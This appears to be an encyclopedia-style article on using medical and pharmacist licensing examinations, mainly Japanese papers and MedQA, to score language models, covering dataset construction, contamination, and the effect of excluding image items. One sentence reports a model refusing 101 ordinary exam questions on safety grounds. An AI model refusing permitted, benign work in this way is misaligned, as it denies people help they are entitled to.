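# Medical and Pharmacist Licensing Examinations as Tests of Language Models

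## What licensing examinations test and how language models came to sit them

A professional licensing examination is a test that people must pass before a government or licensing board lets them practise a regulated occupation such as medicine or pharmacy. Since 2022, researchers have also given these examinations to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. The examinations are useful for testing models because experts write the questions, each question has an official answer, and models' scores can be compared with those of thousands of human candidates. Many early models failed. The strongest models of 2026 get almost every question right, but this is limited evidence that they are fit to practise, because no profession relies on the examination alone.

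### What the examinations are for

Japanese pharmacy law illustrates how examinations usually fit into licensing. The *Pharmacists Act* (1960), in Japanese Law Translation's English text, allows the health minister to license only people who have passed the national examination, which covers "the knowledge and skills required of a pharmacist". Only graduates of a university pharmacy course, or foreign-trained people whom the minister judges to have equal ability, may sit it. Minors cannot hold a licence even if they pass, and the minister may refuse an applicant with a criminal record. Apart from narrow exceptions for doctors, dentists and veterinarians, only licensed pharmacists may dispense medicine in Japan. The written paper comes late in the process, after candidates have spent six years at university.

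Countries differ in when candidates take licensing examinations relative to their supervised practice. Kasai, Kasai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations* that Japanese medical students take a single national examination in the last of their six years and get most of their hands-on clinical work afterwards, in a two-year residency. Candidates for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) take three Steps over several years of medical school and residency. In *USMLE® Step 1 & 2*, the American Medical Association (AMA) describes Step 1 as testing basic science, Step 2 CK as testing the clinical knowledge a doctor applies under supervision, and Step 3 as testing readiness to care for patients independently. According to USMLE, each state's medical board issues licenses under its own rules; the two organisations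 that own the examination do not issue them.

American pharmacists take the North American Pharmacist Licensure Examination (NAPLEX) shortly after they graduate. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), which owns the exam, calls it "just one component of the licensure process" on its candidate page, *NAPLEX*. Candidates have six hours to answer 225 questions, according to NABP's *Examination Format*. Only 200 count toward the score. The other 25 are being tried out for future exams, and candidates can't tell which they are. Most questions are based on a patient profile or medical record that candidates must scroll through before answering, and they can't go back to change an answer.

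The biggest difference between Japan and the United States for testing language models is that Japan publishes its licensing examinations, while the owners of the American ones keep their questions confidential. Japan's health ministry releases the papers with the official answers, and *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 48,862 of these questions from the examinations of eleven health professions between 2005 and 2025. In the United States, NAPLEX candidates must accept a nondisclosure agreement, and outsiders get sample items and an official practice test. Under USMLE (2025) policy, posting or discussing examination content on a website is "irregular behavior", and USMLE's *Irregular Behavior* warns candidates that a test-preparation company breaks the law if it gives access to real questions.

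Both arrangements have drawbacks. Researchers can give a model a complete Japanese exam, exactly as human candidates saw it, but that exam may have been in the model's training data. For the American exams, researchers have to use practice questions and imitations, so they cannot say what the model would have scored on the real exams.

### The parts of a question

Take an invented question in the style of the Japanese pharmacist paper:

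> A 68-year-old man takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Which two of the following would strengthen its effect?
> 1. Rifampicin  2. Fluconazole  3. Carbamazepine  4. Amiodarone  5. Natto

The whole question is an *item*. The text before the options is the *stem*, the official answer (options 2 and 4) is the *key*, and the wrong options are *distractors*. Good distractors seem plausible to candidates with partial knowledge. Rifampicin, carbamazepine and natto, a dish of fermented soybeans rich in vitamin K, all interact with warfarin but weaken its effect, so a candidate who remembers only that they interact cannot rule them out.

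If the stem came with a graph of warfarin levels in the blood, this would be an *image item*. Image items also include those with photographs, scans, diagrams or chemical structures. Researchers whose models could not read pictures often dropped these items and kept the *text-only subset*. *Accuracy* is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items counted, so it depends on which items are included. For example, the same 134 correct answers by an older model come to 38.8% of a full pharmacist paper and 47.2% of its text-only items. The *pass mark* is the score, plus any other conditions, that a human candidate must meet in a given year.

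Testers also choose how to present the item to the model. A *zero-shot* test gives no solved examples, while a *few-shot* test puts a few solved items first; Kasai and colleagues used three from the 2006 physician examination. The model may answer immediately with two numbers, or it may first write out its reasoning about each option, noting for example that fluconazole slows the breakdown of warfarin in the liver. This written reasoning is called its *chain of thought*. Some models show *position bias*, favouring an option because of its letter or place in the list, regardless of its content. In *open-ended format*, the tester removes the five options and asks which drugs strengthen warfarin's effect, so the model can no longer work by elimination.

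A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its developers added no more text to its training data. If that data included a test item or its key, the result is affected by *contamination*. A likely source is a *question bank*, a published or commercial collection of past or imitation examination questions, often with explanations. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. The same examination may therefore be a valid way to screen pharmacy graduates but a poor way to choose software for a pharmacy.

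### The 107th pharmacist examination

The 107th Japanese National License Examination for Pharmacists (JNLEP, or JNEP in some papers) has an unusually complete record of use with language models. Hiroyasu Sato, who works in a hospital pharmacy department in Abashiri, Japan, and several colleagues have given it to one generation of models after another. Sato and Ogasawara (2024) describe its design in *ChatGPT (GPT-4) passed the Japanese National License Examination for Pharmacists in 2022*. It has 345 items in nine subjects: 95 in practice; 40 each in hygiene, pharmacology, pharmaceutics and pathophysiology; 30 in regulations; and 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. The first 90 items are "essential" and ask for one answer out of five. The other 255 are "general" and ask for one or two. A two-answer item earns credit only if both answers are correct, so a blind guess succeeds one time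 in ten instead of one in five.

The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2022), in *第107回薬剤師国家試験合格基準及び正答について*, its notice of the pass criteria and answers, set these conditions, all of which a candidate had to meet:

- at least 434 of 690 points overall, or 62.9%, at two points an item;
- at least 70% on the essential items, and at least 30% in each subject within them (physics, chemistry and biology count as one group);
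- no more than two prohibited choices.

A prohibited choice is an option that a practitioner should never take, and selecting such options can fail a candidate however well the rest of the examination goes. Kasai and colleagues give an example from the physician examination, in which a dying man begs his doctor to let him die that day. ChatGPT chose the reply that offered to help him do so at once, although euthanasia is illegal in Japan. Sato and Ogasawara could not apply this condition to the pharmacist examination because the ministry had not announced which options were prohibited. When a study reports that a model passed the 107th JNLEP, it means the model met the other conditions.

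The ministry's notice is also unusual in listing no correct answer for item 328. Sato and Ogasawara did not enter this item into the model but counted it as correct, so their total is still out of 345.

On 19 and 20 February 2022, 14,124 people sat Japan's national pharmacist examination and 9,607 (68.0%) passed, according to the Japan Pharmaceutical Association's *第107回薬剤師国家試験の結果（抜粋）について* (2022), a summary of the official results. The pass rate was 85.2% for new graduates and 40.8% for people who had graduated from the six-year course in earlier years. In the physician examination held the same month, 91.7% of candidates passed (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *第116回医師国家試験の合格発表*, 2022). How a model that passes compares with human candidates therefore depends heavily on the profession.

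Sato and Ogasawara cite a mean accuracy of 68.2% among the 12,116 candidates who reported their own scores. This is close to the pass rate only by coincidence, since the pass rate is the share of candidates who passed and mean accuracy is the average share of questions they answered correctly. The mean is also slightly uncertain because about one candidate in seven is missing from it. If most of those candidates did badly, the true mean was lower.

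### From 72.5% to 99.1% on the same paper

In November 2023, Sato and Ogasawara entered the exam questions into GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. An update that September had let the model read images, so they could include the questions with diagrams, which earlier studies had left out. GPT-4 answered 250 of 345 questions correctly, or 72.5%. It met every condition for passing that they could check and beat the human mean by about four points. Its performance was very uneven across subjects, with 36 of 40 right in pharmacology and 7 of 20 in chemistry.

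Sato, Ogasawara and Sakurai (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of 18 Generative AI Models (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity)*, then compared eighteen models, nearly all of which they tested between May and December 2024. Thirteen reached the overall pass mark of 62.9%, and the best, Perplexity Pro, scored 87.2%. Perplexity is built around web search and the exam's answers are on a ministry website, so its score may partly reflect looking up answers. This makes little difference to the trend, though, because OpenAI's o1 answered only two fewer questions correctly.

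By June 2026, scores had hardly any room left to rise. In *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, Sato, Ogasawara and Sakurai (2026) gave four new models all 345 items, once each, in the original Japanese. GPT-5.5 answered 342 correctly.

| Tested | Model | Correct out of 345 | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 250 | 72.5% | Sato and Ogasawara |
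| May 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 134 | 38.8% | Sato and colleagues (2025) |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 294 | 85.2% | Sato and colleagues (2025) |
| December 2024 | Perplexity Pro | 301 | 87.2% | Sato and colleagues (2025) |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 334 | 96.8% | Sato and colleagues (2026) |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 339 | 98.3% | Sato and colleagues (2026) |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 342 | 99.1% | Sato and colleagues (2026) |

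The fourth model in the June 2026 test, Claude Fable 5, finished at 69.9% because it refused 101 of the items.

The change is clearer in the number of wrong answers than in the number of right ones, with errors falling from 95 for GPT-4 to 44 for the best model of 2024 and 3 for GPT-5.5. This comparison is better controlled than most in this literature because the questions, language and answer key stayed the same and the testers added no special prompting. Some conditions did differ, though. For example, GPT-3.5 could not take images, so it automatically lost every image item. The exam paper has also been public since 2022, so each new model has had more opportunity than the last to learn from it.

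### The physician examinations

Models reached a passing standard on physicians' questions slightly earlier. In December 2022 Singhal and colleagues at Google reported a model score of 67.6% on MedQA, a public set of USMLE-style questions for which researchers usually take 60% as the human pass mark. That month Kung and colleagues found that ChatGPT performed at or near the passing threshold on USMLE questions. The following March Kasai and colleagues gave GPT-4 the Japanese physician examinations of 2018 to 2023. It passed all six but scored well below what a candidate would get by always choosing the students' most popular answer.

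Those results are now out of date. On the text-only items of the Japanese physician examinations from 2021 to 2025, Xun and colleagues measured 98.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97.9% for GPT-5, neither of which is still a leading model.

MedQA's 60% mark no longer separates good models from weak ones either. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran fourteen models on its 1,273 test questions in September 2026, and all of them beat 60%. The top score was 94.7%, shared by Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. The lowest was 67.5%, almost exactly what Google's very large model scored less than four years earlier, and several of the 2026 models are small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. A higher human-expert baseline still separates the models, since only two of the six smaller ones in the main comparison cleared it.

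Scores this high are hard to interpret. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a model can reach the right option by reasoning through the case, recognising the answer among the choices, or remembering the question from training, and the score is the same in each case. There is less doubt about human graduates, because a pharmacy school or teaching hospital has already seen them work and the law requires the degree as well as the pass. With a model, there are only the answers to judge. Sato and colleagues (2026), who have seen scores on this exam rise from a respectable pass to near perfection, decline to treat 99.1% as direct evidence of clinical competence.

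## How question sets are built from past papers and question banks

Someone has to turn a licensing examination into a data file before a model can be scored on it. A *benchmark* is a test set that many teams reuse, and most medical benchmarks started as a printed booklet, a PDF or a page on a study website. Their builders choose a source and a span of years, extract the text, attach the answers, and decide what to do with questions that have no usable answer. These choices can change a model's headline score by several points even when its answers stay the same.

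### From a ministry PDF to a scored item

Xun and colleagues built JMed48k, a collection of 48,862 questions from eleven Japanese health professions, entirely from material published by the health ministry. For each examination, the ministry publishes a question booklet, a booklet of figures and an answer key. The pharmacist part covers 2012 to 2025, with fourteen papers of 345 items each.

Xun and colleagues extracted the text with MinerU, a program that recognises printed characters and works out the layout of a page. They switched off its table detection because it kept mistaking image captions for tables. In the figure booklets, each picture has a caption giving the section and number of its question, so a script could match pictures to questions. About a quarter of the booklets had a vertical layout in which the program mixed up captions and pictures. The team therefore ran every figure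 booklet through twice, once rotated by 90 degrees, and kept the cleaner result for each image.

The answer key came from the ministry's answer document, and a separate script matched each answer to its question by profession, year, section and question number. No language model supplied answers. A finished record holds the stem, the options, the key and a flag showing whether the item has images. One record from the 2024 physician examination, for example, has a question about which professional may not draw blood even on a doctor's orders. The options are nurse, midwife, public health nurse, pharmacist and clinical laboratory technologist, and the key is pharmacist.

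To test models, Xun and colleagues used only the five most recent years they had for each profession, or 12,577 questions. They removed 93 of these and scored the remaining 12,484. The ministry had withdrawn some of the 93 after the examination. For others, it accepted more than one answer without settling on a key, or its corrections never arrived at a single usable answer. Xun and colleagues kept the 95 questions for which the ministry listed each acceptable answer, and a model gets credit for matching any listed answer.

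Researchers can differ in how they handle questions with no official answer. Sato and Ogasawara counted one such question, item 328 of the 107th pharmacist paper, as correct. The JMed48k rule would remove it from the total. This makes little difference on a long paper, as GPT-4's score would change from 250 out of 345 (72.5%) to 249 out of 344 (72.4%).

Checking took much more work than extraction. Scripts looked for missing fields, duplicate question numbers and answers that did not match any option, and people compared the flagged records with the original PDFs. Xun and colleagues also hired a Japanese-language correction firm to review the output. The log lists more than 26,700 corrections, about 92% of which only standardised image file names or the order of option labels. The most important for scoring were 55 corrections to the answer key, or roughly one for every 900 questions. Errors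 at this rate would have made little difference to a model scoring 60%, but a model scoring 99% misses only about one question in a hundred, so they could account for roughly a tenth of its apparent mistakes.

The last step is to publish the question set. Xun and colleagues also release the questions they excluded, with the answers left blank, so that other researchers can check the exclusions.

Some question sets are checked less thoroughly. For *KokushiMD-10*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) also started from the ministry's PDFs, collecting 11,588 questions from ten professions for 2020 to 2024. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, a picture of each question together with the official answer, and had it write out the record. Scripts then searched for gaps and duplicates, and human annotators reviewed selected samples. A language model can replace a badly printed word with a plausible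 one, which is harder to spot than the garbled characters that ordinary text recognition leaves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also took the finished test and had the highest text-only score in five of the ten professions. It is unclear whether transcribing the questions gave it any advantage.

IgakuQA, the set of physician papers on which GPT-4 passed all six years from 2018 to 2023, combines official and commercial material. Kasai and colleagues took the questions and answers from the ministry's website and kept the image items, about a quarter of the total, even though the models they tested could not see pictures. The sorting of questions into 28 medical subjects came from commercial preparation books, as did the share of students who picked each option, which is the basis for the comparison with the students' most popular answers.

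### Official papers and preparation websites

YakugakuQA covers the Japanese pharmacist examinations of 2012 to 2024. Ono, Sukeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Japanese Language Model and Three New Evaluation Benchmarks for Pharmaceutical NLP*, collected its questions, answers and explanatory commentaries from Yakugaku Lab, an exam-preparation website, rather than from the ministry's files. The website reproduces the ministry's official questions, but the commentaries are not official.

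Taking the questions second-hand adds another chance for errors, and there is little record of how the builders dealt with them. Ono and colleagues write that they processed the material manually. EQUES, the company behind the project, describes the parsing as automatic on the page that accompanies the data, *YakugakuQA* (2024). Both could be true of different stages, but neither account comes with a log of corrections like the one for JMed48k.

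The release has more than 4,000 questions, and Ono and colleagues tested models on 3,021 of them. They left out the rest because those questions depend on images, which the released data doesn't include, though it flags the questions affected. The thirteen papers had 345 items each, or 4,485 in total, so the tested set is about two thirds of what human candidates faced. It includes 217 of the 345 items in the 107th paper (2022), while Sato and colleagues' text-only subset of the same paper has 284. Two researchers can therefore both report "text-only accuracy on the 2022 examination" for noticeably different sets of questions.

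In MedQA, the set on which Google's model scored 67.6% in 2022, the distance from the real examination is much greater. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, present it as a collection from medical board examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. They also state that it mixes real examination questions with mock tests, and their appendix lists the websites they used:

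| Part of MedQA | Questions | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 12,723 | Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, three exam-preparation sites |
| Mainland China | 34,251 | Offcn, an exam-preparation site |
| Taiwan | 14,123 | The official national examination website |

By this list, 77% of MedQA came from preparation websites, including all of the English questions, which most researchers mean when they report a MedQA score. Jin and colleagues' dataset statistics do not separate real questions from mock ones. Since the owners of the USMLE keep its questions confidential, most of the American questions are probably imitations.

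To stay within fair use under copyright law, the builders also shuffled the answer options of the American and mainland Chinese questions and randomly deleted one wrong option from each. That left four options instead of five and raised the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%.

The journal version, *What Disease Does This Patient Have?* (2021), makes the source of the questions harder to see. Its main text links them to the official examination websites, including the USMLE's. The appendix still explains that the authors scraped question banks for the American and mainland Chinese parts, but a reader who skips it would conclude that the questions are official.

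Many later researchers describe MedQA's questions as coming from medical exams. *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (2023) describes the English questions as taken from professional medical board exams. Liu and colleagues list MedQA among datasets developed from national licensing exams, and Ono and colleagues describe it similarly. However, the American part of MedQA is better described as a sample of American exam-preparation questions from around 2020.

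*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal et al., 2022) describes MedMCQA as more than 194,000 four-option questions covering 21 subjects, from the Indian AIIMS and NEET entrance examinations, which select doctors for postgraduate training. These examinations don't license anyone, though Liu and colleagues also list MedMCQA among sets drawn from licensing exams. KorMedMCQA does fit that label, since its questions come from the Korean licensing examinations for health professions.

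A "licensing exam benchmark" can be a complete official paper, part of one, or questions that a company wrote to resemble one. These differences affect how a score can be interpreted. A pass mark applies to a particular paper, so it makes sense to say that GPT-4 passed the 107th pharmacist examination. Researchers use 60% as a pass mark on MedQA, but nobody set that mark for its mixture of real and mock questions. Jin and colleagues chose not to report human scores on MedQA, because the best students get nearly full marks while the weakest fail. Answer keys also differ in authority, since the ministry corrects its answers in public and a website's editors may not.

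Preparation questions can still be used to rank models. They are often good questions, and a model that does better on MedQA than another probably knows more medicine. But these results do not show what either model would have scored on the actual examination.

### Pharmacist examinations in five countries

Researchers have given models pharmacist examinations, or imitations of them, in at least five countries. The Taiwanese study, *Performance of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4* (2025), used the official questions from February 2023. The South Korean study, *Large Language Models Pass the Korean Pharmacist Licensing Examination*, covers 27 models and six years of exam papers, in Korean and in English translation. For mainland China, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combined several sources in *Assessing LLMs' Performance*. Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues (2025) used American questions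 in *DrugRAG*. The table lists these alongside the three Japanese sets.

| Examination | Source of the questions | Years | Items kept | Image items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 107th paper (Sato and colleagues) | Official paper | 2022 | All 345 | Kept |
| Japan, YakugakuQA | Preparation website copying official papers | 2012–2024 | 3,021 | Removed |
| Japan, pharmacist part of JMed48k | Ministry PDFs | 2021–2025 | 1,721 | Kept; 430 items scored separately |
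| South Korea | Past papers | 2019–2024 | No count in the abstract | No rule in the abstract |
| Taiwan | Official paper | 2023 | 413 of 450 | 37 removed |
| Mainland China | Official notices, preparation books and public question banks | 2017–2021 | 2,306 | Removed, along with tables |
| United States | PharmacyExam, a preparation company | No examination year | 141 | No rule given |

The American question set differs most from the others because NAPLEX questions are confidential. Kazemzadeh and colleagues instead took 141 multiple-choice questions from PharmacyExam and matched the real exam's published content areas, with 40% of questions on assessing patients and planning treatment, for example, and 5% on pharmacy management.

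Earlier teams used other substitutes for real NAPLEX questions. Kazemzadeh and colleagues report that Angel and colleagues measured 78.8% for GPT-4 on 137 questions and 87.1% on 225 questions in a later study, and that Ehlert and colleagues measured 87% on questions from the publisher McGraw-Hill. The eight-point range could reflect easier questions, a newer version of GPT-4 or different prompts. If the questions came from a public exam paper, another team could find the cause by running them again. Nobody outside the testing organisation can check which of these question sets is closest in difficulty to the real NAPLEX.

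Kazemzadeh and colleagues' comparison used only 141 questions, which adds further uncertainty. GPT-5 scored highest, at 92%, with a margin of error of about four and a half points either way, and its lead over Claude Opus 4.5, at 87%, was not statistically significant. The professional practice and management areas each make up 5% of the questions, or about seven, which is far too few to show whether a model is weak in either.

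The Chinese study has plenty of questions, but their source is less certain than if they had all come from a single official file. Wang and colleagues combined official notices with preparation books and public question banks, removed duplicates and incomplete entries, and reviewed each question by hand. They chose the years 2017 to 2021 because they thought newer questions were more likely to have circulated online and reached the models' training data. This reasoning is hard to follow, since older papers have had longer to circulate.

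### Subjects, years and averages

Pharmacist examinations also differ in content, including how many of their questions cover local law. Regulations account for 30 of the 345 items (9%) in the Japanese paper, and pharmacy administration and law account for 50 of the 450 (11%) in Taiwan's. In the Chinese set, legislation and ethics make up one of the four units and 26% of the items. A model that is strong in pharmacology but weak in local law would score highest in Japan and lowest in China, but the difference would not mean it was a better pharmacist in Japan.

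Dropping items also changes the mix of subjects. YakugakuQA keeps only three of the 107th paper's 20 chemistry items, because chemistry questions so often depend on a drawn structure. Over all thirteen years the set has 47 chemistry items and 705 on pharmacy practice, so being bad at chemistry lowers a model's overall score very little.

How much it loses depends on the averaging method. The usual method counts every item equally, so large subjects dominate. The alternative is to work out the accuracy in each subject and then average those figures, so that every subject counts equally and a single chemistry item in YakugakuQA has fifteen times the weight of a practice item. Ono and colleagues report the first kind of average and also publish the score for each subject, which makes it possible to work out the second. One can also weight the subjects as the 107th paper did, which gives an idea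 of the result with the real subject mix restored:

| Model | Every item equal (published) | Every subject equal | Subjects weighted as in the 107th paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.9% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow-70B | 70.9% | 67.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| o1-preview | 87.9% | 88.4% | 87.6% |

The models' answers are the same in every column. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scores about three points lower when every subject counts equally, because it got only 18.2% of the chemistry items right. OpenAI's o1-preview gains half a point because chemistry and physics were among its better subjects. Its lead over Llama-3.1-Swallow-70B, a Japanese-adapted version of Meta's Llama, grows from 17 points to nearly 21. The last column is only a rough guide because it is based on the assumption that the removed chemistry questions were no harder than those that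 stayed.

The overall scores for JMed48k weight each of the eleven professions equally. This can be sensible for measuring how well a model does across the whole health workforce, but it gives some very small groups a lot of influence. Dentistry has 771 image items and public health nursing has 36, so one public health nursing question counts as much as about 21 dental ones. Hulu-Med 32B, a model specialised for medicine, has a published score of 36.8% on the image items. Counting every item equally raises its score to 40.8%, mostly because the model did much better on the physician questions than on nearly everything else. The same change raises Claude Sonnet 4's score from 57.7% to 59.4%.

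The mix of subjects in a question set can decide whether a model passes. Taiwan holds its pharmacist examination in two stages, the first on basic science and the second on clinical subjects. GPT-3.5 scored 53.2% on the basic stage and 64.8% on the clinical stage, for a combined 59.1%, just short of the 60% threshold. A study that used only the clinical questions could therefore have reported that GPT-3.5 passed. The 37 questions that the researchers removed because of their images all came from the basic stage, so the combined score gives slightly more weight to clinical subjects than the full examination does.

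In the Chinese study, the choice of years affects scores, though less than the choice of subjects does. Wang and colleagues publish the number of correct answers for each unit in each year, which can be added up to give yearly scores. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, got 92.2% on the 2017 questions and 87.4% on the 2020 questions, while GPT-4o stayed between 70.6% and 72.9% in all five years. With about 460 questions a year, some of DeepSeek-R1's five-point spread is probably due to chance. Testing the two models on 2017 alone would have shown a gap of nearly 22 points, compared with about 16 on 2020 alone.

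The differences between units were larger. GPT-4o got about 60% on pharmaceutical foundations, which relies most on factual recall, and 82% on dispensing and prescription review. The foundations unit has 599 items and the dispensing unit 508, so GPT-4o's higher-scoring unit counts for less in its average.

Adding up the unit counts also reveals a mistake in the headline result. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 answered 2,076 of the 2,306 questions correctly (90.0%), which matches the sum of the unit counts. For GPT-4o they report 1,754 correct (76.1%), but the unit counts add up to 1,654 (71.7%). The difference of 100 looks like a slip in addition or copying. If the unit counts are right, DeepSeek-R1's lead is about 18 points, not the 14 in the abstract. The error is larger than most of the averaging effects in this section, and readers could not have found it if the study had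 published only the two percentages.

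## What happens to the score when image questions are removed

Most early tests of language models on licensing examinations left out questions with images. Ishida and Hanada (2024), in *Potential of ChatGPT to Pass the Japanese Medical and Healthcare Professional National Licenses*, reviewed 22 studies of ChatGPT on Japanese examinations and counted only five that tested it on image questions. The review's summary table has two of the studies the wrong way round, as Sato and Ogasawara supplied images and Kasai and colleagues did not.

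Leaving out the image items usually raises a model's score, sometimes by enough to turn a fail into a pass.

### GPT-4 on the 107th paper

In April 2023, before GPT-4 could read diagrams, Kunitsu gave it the 107th and 108th pharmacist licensing exams in Japanese for *The Potential of GPT-4 as a Support Tool for Pharmacists* (2023). The 107th exam has 344 items, excluding item 328, which has no official answer. Kunitsu could enter 284 of them, and GPT-4 got 222 right. In November 2023, Sato and Ogasawara gave GPT-4 the diagrams as well.

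| Study | Treatment of image items | Correct | Items counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunitsu | Left out | 222 | 284 | 78.2% |
| Kunitsu | Counted as wrong | 222 | 344 | 64.5% |
| Sato and Ogasawara | Left out | 228 | 285 | 80.0% |
| Sato and Ogasawara | Given to the model | 250 | 345 | 72.5% |
| Sato and Ogasawara | Only these items counted | 22 | 61 | 36.1% |

All five figures describe GPT-4 on the same examination. A weighted average links them:

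> accuracy on all items = (share of text-only items × accuracy on them) + (share of image items × accuracy on them)

In Sato and Ogasawara's test, about 82.3% of the items were text-only and 17.7% had images, so the formula gives 0.823 × 80.0% + 0.177 × 36.1% = 72.2%, compared with the published 72.5%. The difference seems to come from item 328, which they credited as correct, and their two groups add up to 346 items instead of 345. In Kunitsu's stricter count, accuracy on the image items is zero, so the result is 0.826 × 78.2%, or about 64.5%.

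Rearranging the formula shows how much a team gains by leaving the image items out:

> gain = share of image items × (accuracy on text-only items − accuracy on image items)

For GPT-4 with images, removing the image questions raises the score by 0.177 × 43.9, or nearly 8 points. Sawamura, Kohiyama and colleagues (2024) found almost the same pattern over five years of physical therapy exams in *Performance of ChatGPT 4.0 on Japan's National Physical Therapist Examination*. ChatGPT got 662 of 829 text-only items right (79.9%) and 55 of 151 items with images or tables (36.4%), for 73.2% overall. These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts and differ from its published percentages by up to a point.

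The effect of removing image items can depend more on their share of the exam than on the model's accuracy on them. In Xun and colleagues' results for JMed48k, GPT-5 scored 92.9% on text-only items and 82.6% on all items in the dentists' papers, where 44% of items have images. In the nurses' papers, where 4% have images, it scored 96.2% and 95.4%, even though its accuracy was 18 points lower on image items than on text-only ones.

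If a model does equally well on image and text-only questions, removing the image questions doesn't change its percentage score. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o on the Japanese Medical Licensing Examination* reports that the model scored 93.5% on the 92 image questions in the 2024 physician exam and 93.2% on the 308 text-only questions. Removing the image questions would also make little difference to the scores of the strongest models of 2026 on the 107th pharmacist exam. GPT-5.5 missed only three of the 345 questions, so its text-only accuracy is within a point of its overall 99.1%, whichever kind of question it missed.

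### When the choice decides a pass

GPT-4 seems to have passed the 107th paper even with every image item counted as wrong, leaving aside the rule on prohibited choices. Its overall score cleared the 62.9% pass mark under either of Kunitsu's counts. It also got five of the fifteen essential physics, chemistry and biology items right, which meets the required 30% because the ministry pools the three subjects. Kunitsu thought it had missed this condition because it got only one of the five chemistry items right.

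The 108th paper, held in February 2023, had a higher pass mark of 235 correct answers out of 345, or 68.1%. Kunitsu could enter 288 items (the abstract gives 287, but the tables add up to 288), and GPT-4 got 217 right. This is 75.3% of the text-only items, which is above the pass mark, but only 62.9% of the whole paper, which is below it.

GPT-4 was 18 correct answers short of passing, with 57 image questions unanswered. Blind guessing would have added about 11 at most. If GPT-4 had been able to see the diagrams and had got 36.1% of those questions right, as it did on the 107th paper, it would have gained about 21 and just passed. The text-only score of 75.3% does not show how close the result was.

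The same problem appears in much newer results from Xun and colleagues, who pool each model's text-only and image answers and count how many of 55 examinations (eleven professions, five years each) it would pass. DeepSeek-R1, which cannot take images, passes all 55. Qwen3.5 VL 397B, which can, passes 53, despite scoring higher on the text-only items (86.5% against 83.1%). DeepSeek-R1's pooled scores are identical to its text-only scores in every profession, so the table must leave out its image items while counting the other models'. If those items counted as wrong, DeepSeek-R1 would score about 65% on the physicians' papers and 43% on the dentists', well below the median pass marks of 73.7% and 65.0%.

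Rankings can change too. In the comparison of eighteen models by Sato and colleagues, o1-preview had the best text-only score on the 107th paper, 271 out of 284 (95.4%). It could not take images, so it got none of the 61 diagram items and came seventh overall, with 78.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's newer version was seven points behind it on text but read 47 of the 61 diagrams correctly and finished on 86.0%. (The text and diagram counts do not always add up to the published totals. They are one short for o1-preview, and for Claude 3 Sonnet they are 16 too high.)

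### Which questions disappear

As with YakugakuQA, the missing items come mostly from a few subjects. Kunitsu's count for the 107th paper shows where all 60 came from:

| Subject | Items | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Biology | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Hygiene | 40 | 11 | 29 |
| Pharmaceutics | 40 | 11 | 29 |
| Physics | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Practice | 94 | 3 | 91 |
| Pathophysiology | 40 | 2 | 38 |
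| Regulations | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| Pharmacology | 40 | 1 | 39 |

Chemistry, biology, hygiene and pharmaceutics make up about a third of the exam but account for 48 of the 60 removed questions. The text-only subset therefore has a larger share of questions on pharmacology, disease and practice, which GPT-4 mostly answered well. Removing the image questions also cut 30% of the theory questions, GPT-4's weakest block, but only 10% of the practical ones.

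Removing image questions can leave too few items to show how well a model knows a subject. On Kunitsu's text-only subset, GPT-4 scored 75% in chemistry, about the same as in the practice section, but the chemistry score came from only four questions. When Sato and Ogasawara gave it all 20 chemistry items, it got seven right. Chemical structures were still difficult a year later, when the best of the eighteen models could read only 11 of the 19 items that contained them.

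Teams also disagree about which items need an image. Kunitsu kept four chemistry items from this pharmacists' paper, Sato and Ogasawara kept six, and the YakugakuQA collection has three. Studies differ more on the physicians' 2023 paper, which has 400 items. Sato and Ogasawara list three studies that entered 254, 290 and 389 of them. According to Ishida and Hanada's table, GPT-3.5 scored 50.8% in the study with 254 items and 55% in the one with 389, both from March 2023. The study that used more of the paper had the higher score, the reverse of the pattern for the pharmacists' paper, though chance or different prompts could explain a gap this small.

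### Comparing a partial score with human candidates

The pass mark and the candidates' average both cover the whole exam, including the image questions. Sato and Ogasawara point out that candidates' scores on the text-only questions are unknown, which makes it hard to compare a text-only score with human ability. GPT-4's 80.0% on the text-only questions is nearly 12 points above the candidates' 68.2% average on the whole exam. If candidates averaged, say, 50% on the image questions, their text-only average would be about 72%, and GPT-4's lead would shrink to 8 points. On the whole exam, its lead was about 4 points.

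*The Performance of ChatGPT-4V in Interpreting Images and Tables* compares candidates' average scores on each type of question in the physicians' 2023 exam with those of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that takes images, on 386 of the 400 items. GPT-4V got 84.5% of the text-only items right, about the same as the candidates. It scored 71.9% on items with images, 13 points below the candidates, and 35.0% on items with tables, where the candidates averaged 83.9%. Overall, it was nearly 7 points behind. A test of only the text items would have made GPT-4V look as good as the average candidate.

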